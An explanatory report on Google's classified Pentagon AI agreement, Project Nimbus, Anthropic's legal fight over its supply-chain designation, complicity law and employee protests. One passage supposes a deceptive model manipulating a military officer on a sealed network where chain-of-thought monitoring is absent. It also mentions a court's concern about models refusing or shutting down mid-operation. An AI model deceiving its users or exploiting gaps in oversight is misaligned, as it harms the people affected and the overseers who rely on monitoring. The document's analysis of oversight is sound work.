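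The five-minute approval is probably the most realistic danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that people are "prone to just accepting recommendations of AI algorithms" without checking the evidence. She was describing military systems that link several algorithms together, so that one program's mistake becomes the next program's input. If an earlier program mistranslated an intercepted call before Gemini processed it, the officer would be approving a ranking of buildings based partly on that error. To oversee the system, she must be able to understand, check and stop what it recommends. That requires time and access to the underlying evidence, and the reported clauses don't guarantee her either one.

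Gemini might also refuse to rank the buildings, or give an answer full of warnings. The department could then ask Google to change the filters, and Google would have to help. Google might learn from the request that someone wants help with targeting, though not which buildings or why. It would have few other chances in this scenario to learn anything.

Where the model runs determines what else Google could see. Google's managers reassured staff that the company was only providing "API access", meaning that the customer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers. With an ordinary commercial API, requests travel to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can scan them for abuse. Turner thinks it would be absurd to send military secrets this way. He guesses that Google installs servers inside a sealed military network, where officers can query the model but nothing goes back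 to Google. If so, "API access" is accurate but not very reassuring, because Google would not see the requests.

This is a guess, and the managers' statement mentioned access "including on Google infrastructure", which might mean a different arrangement for some of the work. But classified networks are designed to keep information from people without permission to see it, so Google's ordinary abuse monitoring is unlikely to reach the officer's prompts. The department could in principle let cleared Google employees monitor them, though none of the reported terms requires it.

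So Google would probably not see the list and could not stop a lawful strike based on it. Only the officer's superiors, military lawyers, inspectors, courts and Congress could stop one, and they are all part of the government that is carrying out the strike.

### How OpenAI's terms compare

Google and OpenAI say they have the same red lines, against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but critics quoted by Axios doubt that the contract language behind those commitments is legally binding. Turner notes that analysts have found wide loopholes in OpenAI's agreement too, but he considers Google's terms weaker.

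The clearest difference is in who controls the filters. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wrote on its blog that its February agreement left it in full control of its "Safety Stack", the safeguards around its model. If the officer were using OpenAI's model and its safeguards blocked the ranking request, the Pentagon could not require the company to remove the block. OpenAI would still have no say over the officer's decision. Any protection depends on how OpenAI sets the safeguards, which it could choose to loosen, and on whether its description of the agreement is accurate.

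### What Anthropic refused to sign

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied the American military since 2024 and did not object to military work as such. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

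These limits would probably not have stopped the officer from getting her list. If she reviews it and a commander orders the strike, a person has made the lethal decision, and the people under surveillance are not Americans. In the version where the software sends targets directly to a drone unit, the use looks like a breach of Anthropic's terms, and the company would have had grounds to object or withdraw. Under Google's terms, the parties have at most agreed that it should not happen. Liguori's opposition to military AI goes well beyond the position that got Anthropic into trouble.

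On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Turner says is normally reserved for compromised foreign firms. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

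Anthropic's legal challenges have produced conflicting results because Hegseth acted under two different laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under one law while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In late August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the other. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had acted in "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

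On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted the government's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

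Google signed less than three weeks after the appeals court had left Anthropic's designation in force, so it knew that refusing could bring the same designation. Turner had urged Google's lawyers to support Anthropic in court, warning that the government could otherwise make the same threat against Google. Microsoft filed a brief in the case, but Google did not. Liguori's phrase "giving away" therefore makes Google's decision sound more voluntary than it was, though the pressure on Google doesn't make the agreement's terms any stricter.

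### Has Google given up restrictions and monitoring?

Liguori's claim of "no restriction, no safeguards" is an overstatement, but it is close to true in practice, since it is hard to name a lawful use that Google could prevent. American law would apply even without the contract, the contract's language on weapons and surveillance probably isn't binding, and Google has reportedly agreed to adjust the filters on request.

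Her charge about "monitoring power" is probably true of the officer's requests, though the best public support for it is Turner's inference about sealed servers. The problem is also not limited to Google, since even a supplier that holds out for strict terms can be unable to see what happens on a secret network. In the San Francisco case, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems, and Lin treated the lack of access as undisputed. Turner writes that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

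Secret operations can still be checked, because an auditor with a security clearance could inspect them without telling Google's engineers about them. Turner drafted a 25-page set of terms that Google could have offered instead, under which an auditor acceptable to both sides would verify that people controlled each use of force. If the government demanded "all lawful use", Google could read the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and decline some of them. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so the monitoring that Google gave up may never have been available. Google could still have made it a condition of signing, but there is no sign that it did.

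Liguori's claim is about "companies" in general, but it fits Google's agreement better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. OpenAI says it kept control of its safeguards, and Anthropic accepted enormous commercial damage to keep two restrictions.

### Is "rogue AI" a distraction?

When Liguori complained to Democracy Now! about talk of agents "going rogue," she was objecting to where people direct their attention. Ette Media connects her criticism with the thesis that AI working as designed is the greater danger, but one can accept her complaint without accepting that thesis.

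Some evidence supports Liguori's view about attention. On 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline, Turner was at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which has a working group on limits for advanced AI, including autonomous weapons. He says nobody else there was bringing up the ultimatum. The association's leaders told members they would be polled on a statement supporting Anthropic, but never held the poll. However, Stuart Russell, who heads its steering committee, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, so a preoccupation with rogue machines can't explain his silence. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration explains part of the general inaction. Turner himself is a counterexample to Liguori's worry, since he is a safety researcher who takes the rogue scenario seriously and spent months trying to stop the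 Pentagon deal.

The critics' best evidence in the comparison of dangers is that military AI is already involved in killing people. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes this point in its introduction, in response to a burst of talk about AI doomsday. Even if nothing malfunctions, a strike based on the officer's list can kill a family living above a correctly identified commander.

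"Works as designed" is a poor description of many other cases, though. Khlaaf worries about systems that make mistakes, which tired or hurried people then accept. If a mistranslated phone call leads to a strike on the wrong building, both the technology and the people using it have failed, but the AI hasn't acted against its makers' wishes. For now, it seems fair to say that human decisions about AI have a clearer record of killing people than AI defying its makers. That record can't establish which will be worse in future, because people who fear a loss of control are worried about an event that could be vastly larger than anything so far, and past deaths are weak evidence of how likely it is.

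The two dangers can also make each other worse, as Turner explains with an example from safety research. Many current models write out a "chain of thought", a rough account of their reasoning, before they answer. It isn't perfectly accurate, but it is one of the better places to look for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Trained people have to do the checking. If Gemini runs on a sealed network without them, a deceptive model is harder to catch, and it also has access to powerful decision-makers and military infrastructure. The lack of outside scrutiny could hide both an unlawful target list and a model that was manipulating the officer who asked for the list.

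Better oversight would therefore help with both, but only up to a point. Turner suggests that the military should train people to watch for deception, with help from CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. Those people might catch a scheming model, but they would be badly placed to stop their own commanders from misusing one that follows instructions, which is the danger Liguori cares about. Preventing that misuse takes someone who has access to the system and does not answer to the people using it.

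### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected governments, rather than software suppliers, should decide how a country fights, since voters can't remove Google's chief executive. Soldiers also need to know that the tools they plan around will keep working, which is why the Washington court gave weight to the possibility of a model shutting down during an operation. The department has a commercial motive as well. In its May announcement it said it wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees its technology, has said it will "never again" rely on a single AI provider.

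This objection is strong against a company that reserves the right to approve individual strikes, but less persuasive against one that states in advance which products it will not sell. Anthropic was asking for limits on what it sold, and a customer who finds such limits unacceptable can normally buy elsewhere. The argument from democracy also assumes that elected representatives have set some limits. When Google signed, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI, though campaigners hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence bill. Until Congress acts, "any lawful purpose" leaves many choices to officials who, like company executives, are unelected. Turner's draft answered the objection sensibly by proposing that Google could retire its own rules if Congress passed substantial legislation on these uses.

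Google defends the agreement partly by presenting the work as normal and worthwhile. It told the press it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Fortune reported that Google also told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Hassabis makes a more substantial argument, which is that Google should work with governments because the world has become more dangerous and nobody can take the survival of democratic values for granted. One can accept all of this and still want stricter terms. A contract could allow missile defence and logistics, which help a democracy defend itself, while requiring a person to approve each attack.

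A more practical defence is that refusing would change nothing, or would hand the work to a less careful company. Events since February support this considerably. Anthropic refused, and within about two months the Pentagon had eight other suppliers. Turner himself accepts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have supplied its models whatever Google did. But he thinks Google could have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier, and that a refusal from a company of Google's size would have emboldened the rest of the industry. That can't be tested now. The defence is also weaker for Google than it would be for a company with exemplary terms. If OpenAI did keep control of its safeguards, one of the rivals that might have replaced Google was more careful than Google on that point.

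Hassabis has another reason for staying involved. He has said that his early attempts to bind Google with formal structures taught him to seek influence through trust instead, because being "at the table" lets him help decide safety questions when they arise. He argued that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". Turner answers that someone at the table faces the same pressure, with shares in the company and friendships to protect. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but there is little evidence of this in the reported contract, since the terms that appear not to be binding are the ones on weapons and surveillance.

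## Is Google complicit, and is the public unaware of it?

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Anyone who calls Google complicit is therefore claiming both that Israel or the United States has done wrong and that Google contributed to it. The second claim can be false even if the first is true. Criminal law, the UN's guidance for businesses and moral philosophy set different tests for how much Google must have contributed and what it must have known or wanted.

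Liguori was making a moral judgement when she told Democracy Now! that she could not in good faith promote AI that benefits humanity "while ignoring that our company was complicit in a genocide". But in the letter to her team, which Breese quotes, she wrote that Google was "officially recognized and listed" as complicit, which sounds more like a legal finding.

### Who has accused Google

She was probably thinking of a report that Francesca Albanese, the UN Human Rights Council's special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, had presented a few weeks earlier, in July 2025. Albanese, an Italian legal scholar, is an independent expert who reports to the UN but doesn't speak for it. *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese, 2025) argued that the killing in Gaza continues partly "because it is lucrative for many". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre,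 which tracks allegations against companies, counts 48 corporate actors in the report, including Google's parent company, Alphabet. But "officially recognized" is too strong. The UN human rights office keeps an official database, but it covers only companies that helped Israeli settlements grow. Albanese wants the UN to extend it to every company involved in the occupation.

Albanese devotes little space to Alphabet. She writes that Defence Ministry spending largely funds Nimbus, and that Microsoft and the Nimbus suppliers provided cloud and AI services when the army's own cloud overloaded in October 2023. She adds that an Israeli colonel later called cloud technology a weapon in every sense of the word and cited these companies. The October 2023 claim matters most because it would tie the suppliers to the opening weeks of the war. But she doesn't separate Google's share from Amazon's, and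 her sources for the claim are a Guardian article about Microsoft and a confidential submission that outsiders can't check.

Her case against Palantir, an American data analysis company, is more specific. She infers that its executives had "knowledge and purpose" from a board meeting they held in Tel Aviv "in solidarity" and from a remark by the chief executive about the Palestinians his company was accused of killing. She offers no comparable evidence about Alphabet's leaders, but her conclusion describes the whole economy around the war as a "joint criminal enterprise". In international criminal law, that term refers to people who share a criminal plan, and she doesn't show that Google shared one.

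De Tommaso (2025), a law lecturer at Middlesex University, called Albanese's recommendations "ambitious". Other reactions were harsher, but none settles whether her facts are right. Israel has long accused her of lacking neutrality, according to Daily Sabah's *Israel pursuing apartheid, genocide, UN rights rapporteur says*. The US government imposed sanctions on her for alleged "lawfare" against Americans and Israelis, a move other UN experts condemned. The Washington Post reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin warned DeepMind staff on an internal forum against citing "transparently antisemitic organizations like the UN".

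Other critics have made the same charge. *AI for War* (Fatafta, 2025), a policy brief for the Palestinian think tank Al-Shabaka, calls systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir "integral" to a genocidal campaign. The Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal group that Breese cites, accuses Google of aiding genocide. The companies grouped together in such lists have very different roles, and evidence against one doesn't automatically count against another.

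### What UN bodies and courts have found

In September 2025 an independent commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council found that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Its report, *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025), concludes "on reasonable grounds" that Israeli authorities and forces had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing members of the group, causing them serious harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group, and preventing births. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy the group as such, in whole or in part, and the commission held that such intent was the only reasonable inference from the evidence.

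This is a serious finding by qualified people, including the chair of the three-member panel, Navi Pillay, a former president of the international tribunal on Rwanda's genocide. But the BBC's *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission of inquiry says* notes that the commission does not officially speak for the UN. Its findings are also not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is the standard for an international arrest warrant, well short of the proof needed for a conviction. The commission asked governments to make sure companies under their jurisdiction were not aiding genocide, and to investigate any that might be.

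Israel called the UN commission's report "false and fabricated" and accused the commission's members of being Hamas proxies, according to Burke's *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission says* (2025). Israel's mission to the UN in Geneva (2025) replied that Israel aims to dismantle Hamas and works hard to limit harm to civilians. Israel had refused to cooperate with the inquiry. It also invokes its right to defend itself after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed 1,200 people, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UN inquiry finds Israel committing genocide in Gaza*.

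The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has not decided whether Israel has committed genocide. South Africa brought the case against Israel in December 2023. The court's 2024 orders require Israel to prevent acts of genocide and let in humanitarian aid, but they are emergency measures, not a ruling that genocide has taken place. Human rights organisations and the UN say Israel has not fully complied, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026). South Africa must reply to Israel's written defence by November 2027, and Israel may answer by May 2029, according to the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* (2026). A judgment before May 2029 is very unlikely.

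Two other cases could affect the outcome. Until the ICJ ruled against Myanmar in November 2026, it had never found a state guilty of committing genocide, as The Jerusalem Post's *ICJ Myanmar genocide ruling could impact Israel's Gaza case* noted shortly before the ruling. The Israeli newspaper Maariv reports that the judges took a broader approach to proving intent, which experts think may help South Africa's case against Israel. But EconoTimes' *Myanmar Genocide Ruling May Influence Arguments in Israel’s Gaza Case* (2026) stresses that the proceedings remain separate.

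In the other case, Nicaragua accuses Germany of "facilitating genocide" by backing Israel. Germany asked the judges in September 2026 to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the court may have to decide what a supporter must know to count as an accomplice. Its decision would be about states, since nobody can sue a company there.

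Google could be complicit in Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory as well as in genocide. In July 2024 the ICJ advised that Israel's presence in the occupied territories is unlawful and that states should prevent trade and investment that help to maintain it. The opinion isn't binding, but no court has yet decided the genocide charge. One Nimbus customer, the Israel Land Authority, allocates land in the West Bank. A critic of Google might therefore have a stronger legal case about the occupation than about genocide, which Liguori emphasises.

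### Could anyone at Google be guilty of a crime?

Albanese summarizes the test for criminal complicity in an annex to her report. She writes as an accuser, but she cites the main rulings. To be guilty of aiding a crime, a person must give help that affects the crime and must know that the help will assist it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "substantial" effect, while the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the gravest crimes, has accepted less. But the ICC's statute also requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A trader who sells trucks to a militia only for the money, knowing that it is planning a massacre, could be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's rule but not under the ICC's.

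Complicity in genocide is even harder to prove, because the helper must at least know that the main offender intends to destroy a group. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government the raw materials for mustard gas. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any genocidal intent.

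The best evidence of complicity through Nimbus concerns what Google knew. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a specialist in the laws of war, told The Intercept (2025) that the company's January 2021 risk assessment suggested "at least the awareness of the likelihood of violations". The plan to have Google's cloud chief personally approve the contract, with full knowledge of the risks, would also help a prosecutor, because a criminal case requires an individual who knew.

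Still, foreseeing abuses in the West Bank in 2021 doesn't mean Google knew about a particular crime in Gaza three years later. Andreas Schüller, of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, argues that a company must react as the risk of misuse grows and that doing nothing raises its risk of liability. His argument is persuasive here because Google kept supplying Israel through years of public allegations. Google would argue that it couldn't know about abuses it had no way to see. A court might give that defence little weight because Google foresaw that it would lack visibility and signed anyway.

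Google's purpose appears to have been commercial. It hoped to earn billions from its Israeli data centre, and no published document suggests that anyone at the company wanted Palestinians to suffer. This makes a prosecution at the ICC very unlikely.

Whether Google contributed to any crime is unknown. A prosecutor would have to show that Google's service affected a particular strike, arrest or demolition. The published evidence of that kind concerns either Amazon's cloud or Google Photos, which isn't part of Nimbus. An investigator would also struggle to find out more, because the contract puts Nimbus under exclusive Israeli jurisdiction and requires Google to resist foreign requests for data.

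There is even less basis for a criminal case over the Pentagon agreement, because nobody has publicly connected Google's classified work to a specific unlawful act that the company could have aided.

### Could anyone sue?

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the international lawyer who reviewed parts of Google's assessment, thinks a civil suit is more likely than a prosecution. A hypothetical claimant might succeed by showing that Google "knew or should have known" of the risk that Israel would use its software in serious abuses. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than purpose, and Google's own papers provide much of the evidence needed. But the claimant would first need a court that could hear the case. The obvious route in the United States is the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue there over violations of international law. When The Intercept examined the question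 in May 2025, judges had narrowed the statute considerably and had not settled whether it could be used against an American corporation.

There was also essentially no precedent on whether supplying software to an army that commits atrocities makes the supplier complicit, so the law doesn't clearly condemn or clear Google. The nearest examples are inconclusive. IBM's German subsidiary gave $4 million to a Holocaust reparations fund in 2004 over its computing services to the Nazi state, but a donation doesn't establish legal liability. American courts eventually dismissed suits against companies that had supplied apartheid South Africa. Lafarge, a French cement maker, pleaded guilty in the United States over its business in territory held by the Islamic State in Syria, but that case was based on payments to armed groups.

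### The standard Google says it follows

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask much less of an accuser. They are voluntary, but Google says it adheres to them, so it is fair to judge the company by them. They distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. To tell these apart, a company in a conflict zone is supposed to ask itself three questions, which Albanese takes from UN guidance:

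1. Is there an actual or potential harm connected with the company's activities, products or services?
2. Do the company's activities increase the risk of that harm?
3. Would those activities be enough on their own to bring it about?

If all three answers are yes, the company is causing the harm and must stop and make amends. If only the last answer is no, the company is contributing to the harm and must end its contribution, use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains and help repair the damage. If only the first answer is yes, the company is directly linked to the harm and must use its influence over the customer, then consider leaving if that fails. A company that stays linked to serious abuse and does nothing may come to count as contributing.

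For Nimbus, the answer to the first question is yes, since potential harm counts and Google itself predicted it. The answer to the third is no, because cloud storage alone wouldn't cause the harm. The second is disputed because the answer depends on how soldiers use Google's tools. Google is probably increasing the risk if they use them to choose targets or track civilians, but probably not if they use them for payroll. "Directly linked" is therefore the safest description, though "contributing" is plausible, depending on facts Israel hasn't released.

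Albanese goes further, arguing that companies should withdraw from all dealings connected with the occupation and that anyone operating in a conflict will always be at least linked to harm. Taken strictly, that would include a bakery that delivers bread to a barracks, so being "linked" to harm is, on its own, weak evidence of blame.

A more serious problem for Google is that it has limited power to act on the link. The principles depend on a company using its influence, but the Nimbus contract forbids Google from suspending the customer, which is the most obvious way to use it. The principles also expect a company to keep checking for harm, which Google knew it would struggle to do. Regardless of what happened in Gaza, Google signed away the means of meeting a standard it publicly endorses.

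Google Photos is the clearest link between Google and actual harm, as the arrest of Mosab Abu Toha showed. No Nimbus clause prevented Google from acting in this case. The service's rules allow Google to disable an account if someone notifies it of unlawful activity, according to *Alphabet Inc*, a profile by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against such business. Google may have disabled accounts privately, but on the public record it appears to have failed to use the influence it had.

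The Guiding Principles already apply to the Pentagon agreement because they cover potential as well as actual harm. They expect Google to follow up on how people use its models, which will be hard because Google has no veto and probably can't see officers' requests. That is a fair criticism of the terms, but it doesn't show that Google has contributed to any abuse.

### What if another company would have done it?

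Google could fairly say that Israel would have got its cloud without Google's help. Amazon holds the same contract, and a rival would probably have taken Google's half. The argument is even stronger for the Pentagon agreement, because the department's list included seven other suppliers.

Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could have a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research harder. Someone who judges acts only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be doing work he abhors. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz makes a related argument about groups. No single bomber crew made a difference to whether Dresden burned in 1945,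 but Kutz holds the crew members accountable because they intentionally took part in what the group did.

Kutz's argument fits Google imperfectly, because an airman takes part in the bombing, while a cloud company sells a general service to a customer with its own aims. The team of cleared employees who were to train with Israeli security agencies brings Google closer to taking part, though outsiders don't know what the team has done.

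Whether a supplier could be replaced seems to affect mainly how much good its refusal would do. It doesn't show that a supplier who accepts has no part in what follows. A getaway driver can't escape blame by proving that someone else would have driven. If he could, the other driver would have had the same excuse, and neither could be blamed. A replaceable supplier can also influence the outcome through the terms it accepts.

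Recklessness is a simpler moral charge than complicity, and it doesn't require proof that Google's tools killed anyone. Suppose a man lends his car to a friend with a record of drunk driving and promises in writing never to ask where it is going or take back the keys. He has behaved badly even if nobody can connect the car to a crash. There is strong evidence that Google was similarly reckless with Nimbus.

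A defender of Google could reply that Israel is more than a reckless driver, because it is a state with schools, hospitals and real enemies, and its citizens benefit from a modern cloud. That is a good reason to sell Israel cloud services, but a much weaker reason to promise never to cut off any part of the government, including the army, whatever it does.

The Pentagon agreement is less obviously reckless. Google knew what had happened to Anthropic, and people usually blame someone less for a choice made under threat. Courts, inspectors and Congress can also check the Pentagon, at least in principle.

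### Does an engineer on the power grid share the blame?

Liguori worked on neither contract, and no criminal court would connect her with them. Yet she told Biddle that she couldn't stand working for a company that would help kill people or build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

Her phrase "nice face of the devil" has a real argument behind it. A company with controversial military customers benefits from being able to point to cleaner power grids and hardier crops, because such projects attract idealistic recruits, reassure the public and help employees feel good about where they work. If so, her work helped the whole business, including the part she opposed, because it was good, and once she knew about Nimbus, she was giving that help knowingly.

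But nobody has shown that either contract depended on Google's reputation for green research, and any effect of one engineer's work on that reputation must have been tiny. Lower emissions are also worth having whoever pays for them. The accusation would also cover so many people that it would mean little for any one of them. Albanese criticises the University of Edinburgh for holding nearly £25.5 million in Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. By similar reasoning, anyone whose pension fund owns Alphabet shares, or who clicks on its advertisements, helps to sustain the company.

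Liguori bore almost no responsibility for deaths in Gaza, so the second argument is better on that point. But she still had a sound reason to object to her role, because a person can reasonably refuse to be part of a company's good image even if they caused none of the harm behind it. She told Democracy Now! that her difficulty was with the message she was helping to send.

Responsibility also grows with the power to change a decision. In an essay for Transformer, a publication about AI policy, Turner criticizes people far more senior than Liguori. He believes that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, could have stopped the Pentagon deal. He also argues that Dean and Hassabis had taken a pledge that the deal appears to violate, and that anyone in that position should either quit or explain how staying is consistent with the pledge or why they no longer hold it. Turner may overestimate what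 one executive could do, but he is right to ask more of the people Pichai listened to. Liguori, an engineer in another department, asked questions and objected openly, which is probably as much as anyone could demand of her.

### Is the public unaware?

Ette Media offers no survey or other measurement to support its headline. A useful survey would have to ask whether people know that Google sells cloud services to the Israeli government, that the army is a customer, and that Google can't cut it off. General questions about military AI wouldn't show whether they know these facts. Asking whether Google is complicit wouldn't either, because someone could know them all and still disagree that it is.

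Liguori's own history is modest evidence that the public is unaware. When she joined the lab in May 2023, she knew nothing about Nimbus, although The Intercept had described the tools on offer ten months earlier. If an engineer at the company could miss it, many other people probably did too. But she joined before the war, and the New York Times, The Guardian and the Washington Post have all since reported on Google's dealings with Israel, so anyone who wants to know can find out a good deal.

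What people can find out is easier to establish than what they actually know:

| | Published openly | Known mainly through leaks | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Nimbus | The price and the suppliers; the defence establishment as a user; the ban on ending service; an overview of the contract | Google's risk assessment; the consultancy's advice; the team of cleared employees; the coded payments | The adjusted terms of service; Google's role, if any, in the classified Natrolite contract; what the army does with Google's tools |
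| Pentagon agreement | Its existence; the classified networks it covers; the general permission for lawful use | The sentence on weapons and surveillance; the lack of a veto; the duty to adjust filters | The full contract; where the models run; what officers have used them for |

Some of the openly published material attracted little notice until journalists wrote about it. The leaked papers matter more, because they contain nearly all the evidence of what Google foresaw. Without them, the public would have had to rely on Google's assurances. The public cannot know how soldiers have used Google's products, which is the most important question, and most of Google's executives probably don't know either.

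Liguori's claim is therefore strongest when it is narrower than the headline. Google knowingly took a serious risk of helping Israel abuse human rights, under a contract that left it little ability to see or stop the abuse, and outsiders learned how much it knew only because someone leaked its documents. Whether Google has been complicit in genocide depends on an ICJ ruling that is unlikely before 2029 and on military records that Israel keeps secret. The evidence so far on the Pentagon agreement supports a complaint about the risk, but not yet a charge of complicity.

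## What have Google staff tried, and what did it achieve?

Google employees have opposed the company's military work for much longer than Liguori has, through petitions, sit-ins, flyers, private lobbying and resignations. Their one clear victory came in 2018, when Google gave up its part in Project Maven. Nothing they have tried since has ended a contract or visibly changed the terms of one, although they made the Pentagon hesitate in the spring of 2026. DeepMind's London staff are now trying to win a recognised union, which would be the first at a leading AI lab.

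### Petitions

Project Maven used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones as part of choosing targets. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company's leaders resisted at first and then gave way. In June 2018 they announced that Google would not renew its Maven contract when it ran out the following March. The win was partial, because Google finished the work it had agreed to do and the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. But Google also published AI Principles that ruled out weapons, and it became wary of defence work.

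Later petitions achieved much less. In October 2021 more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers condemned Project Nimbus in a letter. They signed anonymously "because we fear retaliation", according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the lab, asked their leaders to find out whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military access to DeepMind's technology and to set up a body to prevent future military use. Time magazine revealed the letter that August, and employees told the magazine they had received no meaningful response. Several hundred people signed another petition after Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025, but Google did not restore the ban.

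More than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter in April 2026, days before Google signed the Pentagon agreement. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Nolan a week later that the letter had about a thousand signatures. Many colleagues still had not heard of the letter, or even of the deal, because Google had never clearly told its staff about the deal. By then the researcher hoped for little more than a promise of greater transparency.

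A petition shows management how many people object, but not how many of them would leave. The resignations in 2018 gave Google some idea of how many would. The later letters came with no such evidence, and Google could ignore them with little consequence.

### Sit-ins, flyers and dismissals

On 16 April 2024, employees opposed to Nimbus occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees within days, saying the protesters had kept colleagues from working. No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the sit-ins, later put the number dismissed at about 50. The protest made Nimbus much better known, but the contract continued, and Google had dismissed many of its most determined critics.

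An AI engineer at DeepMind in London protested more quietly, using internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's supply of technology to the Israeli army. He also signed the 2025 petition. He says Google's human resources department then called him to a meeting and "actively discouraged" him from criticising the change to the AI Principles or connecting the company with Israel's conduct in Gaza. He kept distributing flyers and posters, and Google dismissed him too, in September 2025.

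The engineer, who remains anonymous, has brought a claim in a UK employment tribunal with support from Foxglove, a technology campaign group. He alleges unfair dismissal and discrimination against his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. He also says Google punished him as a whistleblower for trying to warn colleagues that the company was failing to meet its legal obligations on preventing genocide.

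The whistleblowing claim requires a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing that meets the conditions of UK whistleblowing law. He will have to show that he passed on information, not just an opinion about the war. On the discrimination claim, the tribunal will probably have to decide whether Google objected to his belief or to how he spread it. Google told Computer Weekly that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts", but did not say which parts were wrong. It added that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with company policies, which suggests it may argue that he broke those policies.

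The tribunal had not ruled when Computer Weekly reported on the case, shortly after the unions approached Google in May 2026. His lawyer, Michael Newman of Leigh Day, expects the case to be important in showing what protection employees have when they speak out about military use of their employer's products. A win would encourage others, though employment tribunal decisions do not bind later tribunals.

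### Turner's campaign among the executives

Alex Turner, the research scientist who drafted alternative terms for the Pentagon agreement, expected sit-ins and petitions to fail. His campaign began over Google's business with the Department of Homeland Security, whose agents killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in January 2026. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he thought Google could bear to lose a hundred ordinary research engineers but not a few people it could hardly replace. He decided that losing Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, had criticised the immigration agency online and had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

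Dean suggested that Turner email Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian about the Homeland Security work, but none of them replied. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in late February, Turner widened his campaign to include military AI. He posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the industry to stand by Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He approached them privately about a petition to Dean, which gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two. The signatories left protecting foreigners from surveillance out of the petition because they thought a smaller request was more likely to succeed, a decision Turner now regrets.

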